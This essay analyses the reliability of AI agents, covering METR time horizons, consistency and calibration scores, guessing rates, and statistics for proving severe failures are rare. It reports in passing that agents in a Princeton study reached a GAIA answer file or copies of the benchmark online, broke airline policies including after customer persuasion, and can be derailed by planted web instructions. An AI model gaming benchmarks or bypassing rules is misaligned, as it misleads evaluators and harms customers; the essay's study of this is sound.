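Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how parts wear out. It gives the chance of success on a task of length t as e^(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the scale and κ sets the shape. The risk of failure per minute is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton found that κ was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for METR's human testers. Ord accepted the correction and wrote that agents do better than the original model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones.

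The tasks an agent can complete 99% of the time are far shorter than those it can complete 50% of the time. With κ at 0.9, its 99% horizon is about 1/110 of its 50% horizon, and with κ at 0.6, it is less than 1/1,000.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve even if agents didn't become safer as they worked. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 2% risk of failure per minute, the other half carry a 0.1% risk, and neither risk changes. The average risk starts at about 1% a minute. After 100 minutes the agent has failed on most of the riskier tasks, so nearly nine in ten of the tasks still going well are the safer kind, and the average risk has fallen by about two-thirds, to 0.35% a minute.

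Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, has since proved that any of METR's curves with β at or below 1 could come either from tasks that each have a constant risk or from tasks whose risk rises as the agent works. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which.

Zhao avoids this problem by comparing pairs of runs with single runs of tasks twice as long. If risk is constant within each task, an agent should succeed in both of two separate runs of a one-hour task as often as it succeeds in one run of a two-hour task. This holds even if some tasks are riskier than others, as long as the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. For five leading models in METR's older data, the pairs succeeded more often than the single longer runs, which suggests that risk rises during a task, the reverse of the first reading of Hamilton's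 curve. In METR's newer data, the result depends on how the human times were obtained.

I wouldn't rely too heavily on this result. It depends on several assumptions that Zhao says the data can't verify, and the time a task takes a person may be a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. The cleanest test is to give agents the same task at several lengths. Sinha and colleagues did much the same with running totals, and found that accuracy on each turn declined as the task went on.

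The best way to supervise an agent depends on which explanation is right. If risk falls during a run, most failures begin early, perhaps with a misread instruction, and a person should check the plan before the agent starts. If risk rises because mistakes and clutter build up in the prompt, the harness should periodically restart the agent with a clean record. If risk is constant, no time is better than another for a check. And if risk appears to fall only because easy tasks are mixed with hard ones, the supervisor should focus on finding out which tasks the agent can't do and keeping them away from it.

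### Is the 80% horizon catching up?

Skeptics and incrementalists disagree about whether horizons at high success rates will keep pace with those at 50%. METR has published horizons at both 50% and 80% success for enough models to allow a first look. Ord quotes both figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *tdko's Shortform*, by the LessWrong user tdo (2025), gives them for o3 and GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives them for Opus 4.5. Naam gives the 80% figure for Mythos Preview.

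| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% as a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 25% |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 70 minutes | 10% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours or more | about 4 hours | 25% or less |

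During 2025 the 80% horizon grew only from 15 minutes to 27, while the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold. The 80% horizon then rose to 70 minutes and to about four hours within a few months. Over the whole period both horizons grew roughly sixteenfold, so the relative gap between them widened and then may have returned to about where it started.

We can't be sure the gap narrowed, because the last row is the least certain. If Mythos Preview's true 50% horizon is 40 hours, its ratio is 10% and the gap never narrowed. METR also used a newer version of the test, with more tasks, for the last two models, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. And METR calculates the 50% and 80% horizons from the same fitted curve, so a few odd results on long tasks can change its slope and move the two horizons further apart.

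Kwa and colleagues found almost identical doubling times for the two horizons across the models they tested, 204 days at 80% and 207 at 50%. If that pattern continues, the ratio between the horizons will stay about the same, and models will always reach 80% success on tasks of a given length some time after they reach 50%. So far the delay has been about a year or less. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 could do slightly longer tasks at 80% than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done at 50% a year before, and Mythos Preview's 80% horizon passed GPT-5's 50% horizon after about eight months. *The Half-Life Tax*, an online model of what agents cost, reports that Hamilton's κ doesn't vary with model size. If so, bigger models would lengthen both horizons without changing the ratio between them.

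The ratio is also a weaker test of reliability than it looks. With Hamilton's κ of 0.37, METR's human testers would have an 80% horizon only about a twentieth as long as their 50% horizon. That is a lower ratio than any model's in the table, perhaps partly because the human curve pools people of different ability. But few people would conclude that professional programmers are less dependable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A company needs the 80% or 99% horizon to be long enough for its job, and a shrinking ratio matters mainly because it delays reaching that length.

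### Why nobody can read off a 99% horizon

METR's formula can give a 99% horizon for any model, but the answer depends almost entirely on which curve one chooses. For Opus 4.6, assuming constant risk and starting from its 12-hour horizon at 50% gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. METR's logistic curve, drawn through both that point and the 70-minute horizon at 80%, gives 19 seconds. A Weibull curve through the same two points gives seven seconds. The longest of these estimates is almost 90 times the shortest, and most of the data needed to choose between them would have to come from very short tasks that agents almost never fail.

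METR says that measuring horizons this short would require many more tasks, and that very short tasks are difficult to design and to time people on. Very short tasks also differ in kind from longer ones. METR's tasks of under a minute are single steps, such as picking a file, and Kwa and colleagues noticed an abrupt drop in success between those and the longer tasks. A 99% horizon of 19 seconds would therefore describe single steps that hardly count as an agent's work.

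Faulty tasks also matter more when the required success rate is high. If the scoring program is wrong on one task in a hundred, a perfect agent can't score above 99%. Errors in *τ-bench*'s airline tasks were far more common than that. An error rate that barely affects a 50% horizon can make a 99% horizon meaningless. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues weren't confident that they could measure even a 95% horizon.

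An agent may have no 99% horizon. If it fails on 2% of tasks however short they are, its success rate never reaches 99%. Hamilton objects that METR's curve has the error rate approach zero as tasks get easier, even though the best systems keep some background level of random error. The Weibull curve does the same, so switching to it doesn't solve the problem.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have. That's reasonable, but background errors would break the trend at the success rates that unsupervised work needs. A company that wants a 99% success rate on a particular job would learn more by running the agent on it several hundred times than from any extrapolation.

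### Objections to the graph

The most obvious objection is that a 50% success rate is a low bar. Marcus makes it in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after METR published its result for Mythos Preview. Commentators had worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph by solving nearly everything on it. Marcus replied that this was true only at 50%, that there was plenty of room left at 80% and more at 95%, and that a graph that requires only 50% success doesn't measure reliable performance.

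METR chose 50% because it is the easiest success rate to estimate well, which is a good reason when there are so few tasks. It also publishes the 80% figures, which Marcus mentions. I think Marcus is right about the limits of the 50% graph, which measures capability well but shouldn't be used to measure trustworthiness. But the 80% horizon, where Marcus saw room for improvement, rose from 27 minutes to about four hours between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. Marcus also credits much of the recent gain to tools such as code interpreters and verifiers rather than to bigger models. That would matter for the dispute about neurosymbolic AI, but an airline choosing an agent needn't care which part of the system improved.

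The error bars are a more serious problem for individual models. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs some tasks that a model can't do to set an upper limit on its estimate for that model, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. David Rein, who works on the measurements at METR, has warned that the estimate is very noisy.

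The original set had 14 tasks of eight hours or longer. In January, METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks, including 31 of that length, which narrowed the intervals for the models of the time. A month later, Opus 4.6 was too capable for the new set to measure well. Longer tasks are expensive to add because someone has to pay skilled people to spend days on each, and if horizons keep doubling every four months, those tasks will soon be too short as well.

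Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also criticizes the choice of human testers, calling them an exceedingly small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR times a task by the successful attempts alone, and only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for failed attempts, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals by about as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

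The doubling time, though, moved by less than 10% in every version that ErnestScribbler tried. This makes sense because overestimating every human time by a factor of two would double every horizon and leave the growth rate unchanged. Kwa and colleagues were likewise more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data from METR.

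Differences between tasks of the same length could matter more. Zhao cites an analysis by Moss in which accounting for these differences changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. With an error that large, we couldn't tell whether the gap is closing.

Witkin objects mainly to the tasks, citing METR's own list of how they differ from real work. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. The agent never has to deal with other agents. Few tasks limit its resources, and very few penalize a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

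Kwa and colleagues had tested part of this objection by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on both, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messy ones. These results address the objection reasonably well for trends, but not for work messier than any of the tasks tested. METR itself also reports that agents' success drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of an automatic test.

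Context also makes a large difference, because METR's testers start each task without background knowledge, like a new hire. When the researchers tried real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. An 80% horizon of four hours for a newcomer might therefore equal 13 to 48 minutes of an experienced maintainer's time. Naam's estimates for real research tasks inside AI companies, 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, are close to the bottom of that range.

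For trustworthy autonomy, the most important difference between METR's tasks and real work is that METR's tasks rarely punish mistakes. An agent that gives up after ten minutes and one that wipes the database both score zero. Two agents with the same horizon, whatever success rate it is measured at, could therefore do very different amounts of damage when they fail.

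## Measuring consistency and self-knowledge

Suppose two agents each succeed on 80% of their runs. One is steady and always solves the same 80% of tasks and fails the rest. The other is erratic and has an 80% chance of success on every task. A benchmark that runs each task once gives them about the same score, but a company could learn which tasks the steady agent fails and give those to a person. It couldn't do that with the erratic agent, whose chance of getting the same task right eight times in a row is only about 17% (0.8^8).

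Researchers can tell these agents apart with two scores. The first, outcome consistency, is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of successful runs when a task is run several times. A task that always ends the same way scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent scores 0.6², or 0.36. The second, the "every run must pass" score, often written pass^k, is the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of k runs. Over five runs, it is 80% for the steady agent and 33% for the erratic one.

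An erratic agent can be the better choice. If a program takes the majority of five answers, the erratic agent's success rate rises to 94%, while the steady agent stays at 80% because voting can't correct an error the agent makes every time. The erratic agent is worse when its first attempt takes effect immediately, as when it cancels a ticket. An agent that always fails also gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, so the score means little without the success rate.

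### Twelve measures of reliability

The widest test of these qualities so far is by Rabanser and colleagues, who borrowed four dimensions of reliability from how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way each time. Robustness is whether it copes when conditions change. Predictability is whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does. The researchers split these into twelve metrics, which they settled before running experiments so that the results couldn't influence the choice.

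The researchers tested agents built on 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and *τ-bench*. GAIA's questions are ones that people usually answer correctly but that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. The researchers used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set and only the 26 *τ-bench* airline cases with verified answers.

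Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the model allowed it, the researchers turned off the random sampling of words, so the remaining differences between runs came from causes such as rounding errors and server load. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways that imitated how people type, with abbreviations, fragments and small mistakes. In other runs, they renamed the fields in a database's replies, changed the format of dates or made tools fail. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules.

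Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores, which run from 0 to 1. The table below divides the 15 agents into the six most accurate, which averaged 75% accuracy, and the other nine, which averaged 42%.

| A high score means the agent | Lowest to highest | Average of the other nine | Average of the six most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds or fails consistently on the same task | 0.55–0.87 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
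| Takes the same kinds of action each time | 0.77–0.90 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Takes its actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Uses similar amounts of time and money | 0.68–0.81 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Copes with failing tools | 0.81–1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Copes with changed formats | 0.82–1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Copes with rephrased instructions | 0.76–0.96 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| States confidence that matches its success rate (calibration) | 0.36–0.93 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
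| Is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails (discrimination) | 0.54–0.75 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Gives accurate confidence overall (Brier score) | 0.43–0.84 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Keeps to the rules | 0.67–0.99 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Breaks rules only in minor ways | 0.39–0.88 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because averaging could hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. Across the 15 agents, overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%. The researchers conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability have brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

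### Where agents improved and where they didn't

Agents have clearly become better at following rules. On average, the nine less accurate agents broke a rule on about 12% of tasks, and the six most accurate did so on about 3%. The rules for the airline agent covered unauthorised changes, correct amounts of money, identity checks and customers who try to persuade the agent to bypass a policy. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model.

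Consistency has improved much less, but the scores are easier to judge when converted into the chance that two runs of the same task end differently. With five runs per task, that chance is (1 − outcome consistency) × 5/8. It ranges from 8% to 28% across the scores in the table, and from 8% to 12% for the four most accurate agents. Two runs by an erratic agent with 80% accuracy would end differently 32% of the time, so the best agents in the study behave much more like the steady agent.

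Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* supports the same conclusion. Toloka, which sells data and testing to AI developers, ran 18 models on routine office tasks. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 52% of the tasks in all five runs and scored only about 60% even under the most generous scoring method. If it had a 60% chance of solving each task on each run, it would have solved only 8% of them in all five, so most of its failures must have been on the same tasks each time. Sonnet 4.6 solved 36% of the tasks in all five runs, and most of the weaker models solved less than 20%.

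Agents were less consistent in how they worked. They took similar kinds of action from one run to the next but often in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Time and cost typically varied by 20% to 40% of their average, and more on harder GAIA questions, where Claude and Gemini models took many more actions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can do a task in more ways, so their approach varies more between runs.

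The robustness scores are harder to interpret. Most agents appeared to handle failing tools almost perfectly, even though the researchers introduced faults into 20% of tool calls. In the paper's pseudocode, however, the program that creates a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a rising chance of success. All three retries fail about 10.5% of the time, so the agent would get an error on only about one call in 50. The test is therefore mild, which may explain the high scores. Scores this close to the maximum also leave little room for the overall average to rise.

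Rephrased instructions caused more trouble. The agent with the highest overall reliability succeeded about a sixth less often when requests were phrased more casually. The losses were mostly on GAIA. Rebooking a flight allows few valid sequences of actions, which limits the damage from a slight misreading. A web search has fewer constraints, so an agent that misreads the question can stray much further from the task.

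### Two kinds of self-knowledge

If agents mostly fail on the same tasks, a company needs to know which tasks those are, but it can't test every new request five times in advance. The agent's own confidence could help identify them, but only if it has the right properties.

Calibration measures how closely an agent's confidence matches its success rate on average. A well-calibrated agent is right 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. Rabanser and colleagues group runs by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate. Their score is 1 minus the average gap, weighted by group size.

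Discrimination measures whether confidence distinguishes successful runs from failed ones. The researchers take every pair of a success and a failure, and count how often the agent was more confident about the success. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and says "80%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't help identify the failures.

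The paper reports clear progress in calibration, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on *τ-bench* from a very low level, but it stagnated on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models. One agent with 80% accuracy scored 0.54 on discrimination, which is close to guessing. On *τ-bench*, most agents' success rates hardly improved when the researchers counted only the answers the agents were most confident about. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were modest exceptions.

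Even the progress in calibration may be smaller than it seems, because an agent's calibration can improve when it becomes more accurate, without it getting any better at judging when it is right. An agent that always said it was 90% sure would score 0.52 for calibration at 42% accuracy, the average of the nine less accurate agents, and 0.85 at 75% accuracy, the average of the other six. The two groups' actual calibration scores averaged 0.61 and 0.85, so higher accuracy could account for the whole improvement. Some models have changed the confidence they report, though. Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA, and an agent that always claimed 90% would not have been underconfident at that level of accuracy.

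### How well the finding holds up

The two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, and 26 airline tasks is a small sample. An agent that succeeds in 80% of its 130 runs on those tasks fails about 26 times. If those failures are all on the same five or six tasks, its discrimination score depends almost entirely on how confident it happens to be about them.

Rabanser and colleagues also used only one harness for each benchmark, and the choice of harness can greatly affect results. *HAL*, a Princeton University leaderboard from the same research group, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on another benchmark in Claude Code than in the group's own harness, especially after the researchers corrected some grading errors. The group then declared that benchmark solved. It plans to repeat the reliability tests with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which are closer to what people use.

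The safety scores depend on judgments by GPT-4o, a 2024 model older than most of the agents it assessed. Its instructions are sensible (for example, refusing a cancellation that policy forbids doesn't count as a violation), but the researchers acknowledge that such a judge has its own reliability problems. The severity scores are especially uncertain for the best agents, which broke so few rules that each score averages only a handful of cases.

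Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also make an agent look overconfident by marking tasks it confidently solved as failures. When the researchers removed the faulty *τ-bench* tasks, predictability and safety improved for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness did not reliably change.

Rabanser and colleagues have already corrected some of their own mistakes, including a statistical error in the preprint that gave a task zero for outcome consistency unless all five runs ended the same way. A task with four successes out of five now scores 0.36. Reported scores ranged from 30% to 75% under the old formula and now range from 55% to 87%, though the set of models and the harness also changed. The paper still describes outcome consistency as low, which seems a little harsh for agents whose repeat runs agree about nine times in ten, but is fair for a company that needs the same answer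 every time.

Researchers at Princeton University also found that agents could reach a file containing the correct GAIA answers, and that many went straight to copies of the benchmark online. The researchers closed both routes, along with a file path that revealed the benchmark's name, and fixed a fault that had made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. The gap between accuracy and reliability remained after these changes.

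A more basic objection is that the gap will close by itself, because a capable enough agent will also be reliable. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can truthfully say it is 100% sure. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, that today's agents are far from it on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep designing harder benchmarks. They argue that until agents are nearly perfect, two agents with the same accuracy can still differ in ways that matter to a user.

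Their data show that agents with similar accuracy can differ in reliability, but also that more accurate agents tend to be more reliable overall. Two agents with accuracy of 50% and 53% scored 0.55 and 0.73 for outcome consistency, so a repeat run had a different result 28% of the time for the first and 17% for the second. Three agents with accuracy of 79% or 80% had discrimination scores of 0.54, 0.65 and 0.66. But the six most accurate agents are also the six with the highest overall reliability, and across all 15 agents the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92. Part of that correlation exists because calibration rises with accuracy. Even so, these figures make it hard to argue that overall reliability and capability are unrelated. They support the narrower claim that greater capability has brought little improvement in discrimination and uneven improvement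 in consistency.

Small gains can also add up quickly. Rabanser and colleagues note that if the trend in their preprint continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years, though they don't think a straight line is realistic.

The study also includes no models released after May 2026, so it leaves out all versions of GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, which people are using in December. Those models could have better discrimination, and measurements of how often they guess partly indicate whether they do.

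### How often the newest models guess

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge from the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measures what models do when they don't know something. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, it calculates the share that the model gets wrong rather than declines or answers only in part. The company calls this the hallucination rate, though "guessing rate" describes it better. The earlier version, *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 questions in six fields, which a language model wrote from academic and industry sources.

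Leading models differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and Gemini 4 Carbon on 11%. In late October the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 50%, and in November the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, both at maximum effort. These rates are shares of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so 59% doesn't mean Astra gets most questions wrong.

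Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but it was not the best at recognising what it didn't know. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Fable 5.1 scored 46 on this measure, and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. That is roughly 70% of the questions it didn't get right, which is its guessing rate. On the same assumption, Carbon answered about 59% correctly and only 5% wrongly, and didn't fully answer the rest.

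A low guessing rate is not enough by itself, because a model could reach 0% by declining every question. The net score corrects for this, but it deducts only one point for a wrong answer, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. That threshold is far too low for an agent about to send a payment. Testing such an agent would require a heavier penalty of the kind Kalai and colleagues proposed.

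Guessing rates can change quickly between models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra guessed on 51% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, down from 92% for its predecessor. A fall of 41 percentage points in one generation suggests that developers can change this behaviour when they try, even if, as Kalai and colleagues argue, most benchmarks still reward guessing. The 51% can't be compared with the 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

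The test measures recall of facts, which agents can often look up. A model that declines to guess a chemical's boiling point may still report high confidence that it has rebooked the right passenger when it hasn't. Nobody has yet published discrimination scores for the Gemini 4 models on *τ-bench* or GAIA, which would show whether the models' restraint on factual questions carries over to actions.

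### Choosing what to hand to a person

Discrimination largely determines how much an agent can do without supervision. Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks, the agent fails on 200, and staff have time to check the 300 the agent is least confident about. The table shows how many failures they would find, assuming the confidence scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width.

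| Discrimination | Failures among the 300 checked | Failure rate in the 700 left alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (chance) | 60 | 20% |
| 0.54 (lowest of the 15 agents) | 68 | 19% |
| 0.75 (highest of the 15 agents) | 117 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 180 | 3% |
| 1.00 (perfect) | 200 | 0% |

If the agent has the lowest score in the study, asking it which tasks to check is hardly better than picking them at random. If it has the highest, staff find nearly twice as many failures for the same effort, but they still miss 83. To bring the failure rate among unchecked tasks below 5%, they would have to check about 78% of all tasks. To bring it below 1%, they would have to check more than 99%, so the agent would no longer be working on its own.

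Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which the same researchers sent to the US standards agency, concludes that most agents can't be trusted to monitor themselves or to escalate the right cases. Sonnet 5's advantage over GPT-5.4 in the medical audits by Chatrath and colleagues suggests that better discrimination would help even if accuracy stayed the same.

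Calibration still helps a company set a sensible threshold for checking the agent's work. If the company checks only the tasks on which the agent is less than 90% sure, and the agent is right just 55% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, far too many failures will get through. The company can correct for this by comparing the agent's stated confidence with its record on past tasks. It can't correct poor discrimination that way, because adjusting the confidence scores doesn't change how the tasks rank.

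The timing of the confidence question also matters. Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence only after it had finished. They relied on its own rating because customers usually can't see the leading models' internal probabilities. A rating at the end is fine for a draft or a piece of code that someone can still reject. But if the agent has already cancelled a passenger's ticket, it's too late to find out that it was only 40% sure, so the harness would have to ask before every irreversible action.

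## Showing that severe failures are rare

The scores described so far would probably not expose an agent that wipes a customer's records once in 10,000 tasks. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, that agent has a 95% chance of never wiping any records. If it does so once, its score drops by a fifth of a percentage point, the same as for picking a wrong seat. An agent that does the same damage once in ten million tasks would score about the same. To tell the two agents apart, a company has to count severe failures separately, over far more tasks than most benchmarks contain.

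### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has the same chance p of a severe failure on every task, and the tasks are independent of one another. The chance of getting through n tasks without a severe failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that n clean tasks leave plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. The result is called the rule of three. After n clean tasks, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 clean tasks show a rate below 1%. The company in the earlier example, which could accept one severe failure in 200,000 tasks, would need about 600,000 clean ones.

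The 95% means that an agent worse than the limit would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on what the company had reason to believe beforehand. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that someone who starts with no opinion at all should, after any number of clean tasks, give even odds to getting through the same number again. A company whose only evidence is 600,000 clean tasks should therefore think it as likely as not that the next 600,000 will include a severe failure.

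A severe failure during the test doesn't rule the agent out, but it makes the test longer:

| Severe failures during the test | Tasks needed to show a rate below one in 200,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 600,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |
| 2 | 1.26 million |
| 3 | 1.55 million |

The company should choose a row before the test starts. If it extends the test whenever the agent fails, it gives a bad agent several chances to pass, and its real confidence is lower than 95%.

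Good agents often fail this test too. An agent that fails severely once in 400,000 tasks on average has half the allowed failure rate, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 600,000 tasks without a severe failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a rate of about one in 12 million. Failing the test is therefore much weaker evidence against an agent than passing is in its favour.

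An airline that handles 10,000 rebookings a day would reach 600,000 in two months, while a travel agency that handles 50 a day would need 33 years. Checking that many results at $10 each would cost $6 million. But a company whose staff already check every result can collect the evidence as they work, as long as they record the severe mistakes they catch as well as correcting them.

### What breaks the rule

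The rule applies only to the agent as tested, and Pan and colleagues warn that new documents or tools can invalidate the evidence, as a new model can. Artificial Analysis was testing GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so an airline that began a two-month test in September might have finished it just as the model went out of date. The old results probably still provide some evidence if the new version is similar, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no accepted measure of how similar two programs are, so nobody can say how much evidence the old results provide.

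A change in the mix of tasks can also invalidate the result. Suppose the airline's agent can do severe damage only when it cancels a ticket, and 1% of its tasks are cancellations. A run of 600,000 tasks without severe damage then includes 6,000 cancellations, which shows that fewer than one cancellation in 2,000 causes severe damage. If a storm raises cancellations to 20% of tasks, the upper limit on the failure rate across all tasks rises from one in 200,000 to one in 10,000, although the agent hasn't changed.

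Repeating the same tests provides less evidence than the number of runs suggests. A developer might reach 600,000 runs by giving the agent 600 test cases 1,000 times each. If the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given case, this amounts to 600 trials, and a result with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below 0.5%. The best agents aren't quite that consistent, but they fail mostly on the same tasks. In live use, a bad update or a web page with planted instructions that every copy of the agent reads can also cause thousands of tasks to fail at once. A long record without failures may therefore mean only that no such event has happened yet.

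Reviewers also have to notice the failures. If they miss half of them, finding none in 600,000 tasks supports an upper limit on the failure rate of only about one in 100,000.

### The limits engineers found in aircraft software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Their limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By Littlewood and Strigini's figures, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this limit would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

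In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test software to roughly this standard. For a failure probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight, they found that a single test system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With ten thousand systems running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

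They also asked whether engineers could avoid the wait by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 fixes. But finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years, because it would almost never cause a failure.

Aviation authorities set no numerical limit on software errors in the standard that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, on the grounds that no available method could confirm with enough confidence that software met one. Instead, the standard gave guidance on good practice and documentation. A later standard quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* likewise offers no guidance on predicting reliability from software's structure or defect counts. Littlewood and Strigini weren't satisfied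 with relying on good practice, which makes failures less likely but doesn't show how likely they are. They thought that engineers who built a sufficiently safe system wouldn't know it until the system had been in use for a very long time.

They preferred to design the surrounding system so that no complex program had to be that reliable. Guidelines for British nuclear plants assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, however good it looked, so a plant that required greater reliability also had to have a separate safety mechanism.

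The same approach greatly reduces the testing that agents need. Suppose a simple program checks every cancellation before it goes through. If the agent attempts a severely wrong cancellation less than once in 2,000 tasks, and the checker misses fewer than one in 100 of those, the combined rate is below one in 200,000. By the rule of three, the company can show this with 6,000 tasks in which the agent attempts no severely wrong cancellation, and a separate test in which the checker stops all of 300 bad cancellations. That is about a hundredth of the testing needed to measure the combined rate directly. Each result holds with 95% confidence, so the company can be only about 90% confident in both. The 300 bad cancellations also have to resemble the ones this agent would attempt.

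### Judging a system that is still being repaired

Nobody freezes an agent for 600,000 tasks if they can fix it after the first failure. Reliability engineers judge a system under repair by plotting its total number of failures against how much it has been used. The total often follows a power law:

N(t) = a × t^b

Here t is the number of tasks so far, and a and b are numbers fitted to the record. If b is 1, failures keep arriving at the same rate and the repairs aren't helping. If b is below 1, failures are getting further apart, and if it is above 1, the system is getting worse. The current failure rate is b × N/t, which is lower than the average rate N/t whenever b is below 1.

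Suppose an agent's reviewers have caught 20 severe mistakes by its 10,000th task, 40 by its 40,000th and 80 by its 160,000th. The total doubles each time the number of tasks quadruples, so b is 0.5. The average rate over all 160,000 tasks is one severe mistake per 2,000 tasks, and the current rate is one per 4,000. An incrementalist could fairly point to this as a real improvement.

But the rate still has to fall another fiftyfold to reach one severe mistake in 200,000 tasks. With b at 0.5, the rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so the agent would need 2,500 times as many tasks, or 400 million, and would make nearly 4,000 more severe mistakes on the way. If the agent had reached 80 mistakes with b at 0.2, it would need about 7 million tasks and make about 90 more mistakes. The agent is improving in both cases, so a company should ask for the value of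 b and not just whether it is below 1.

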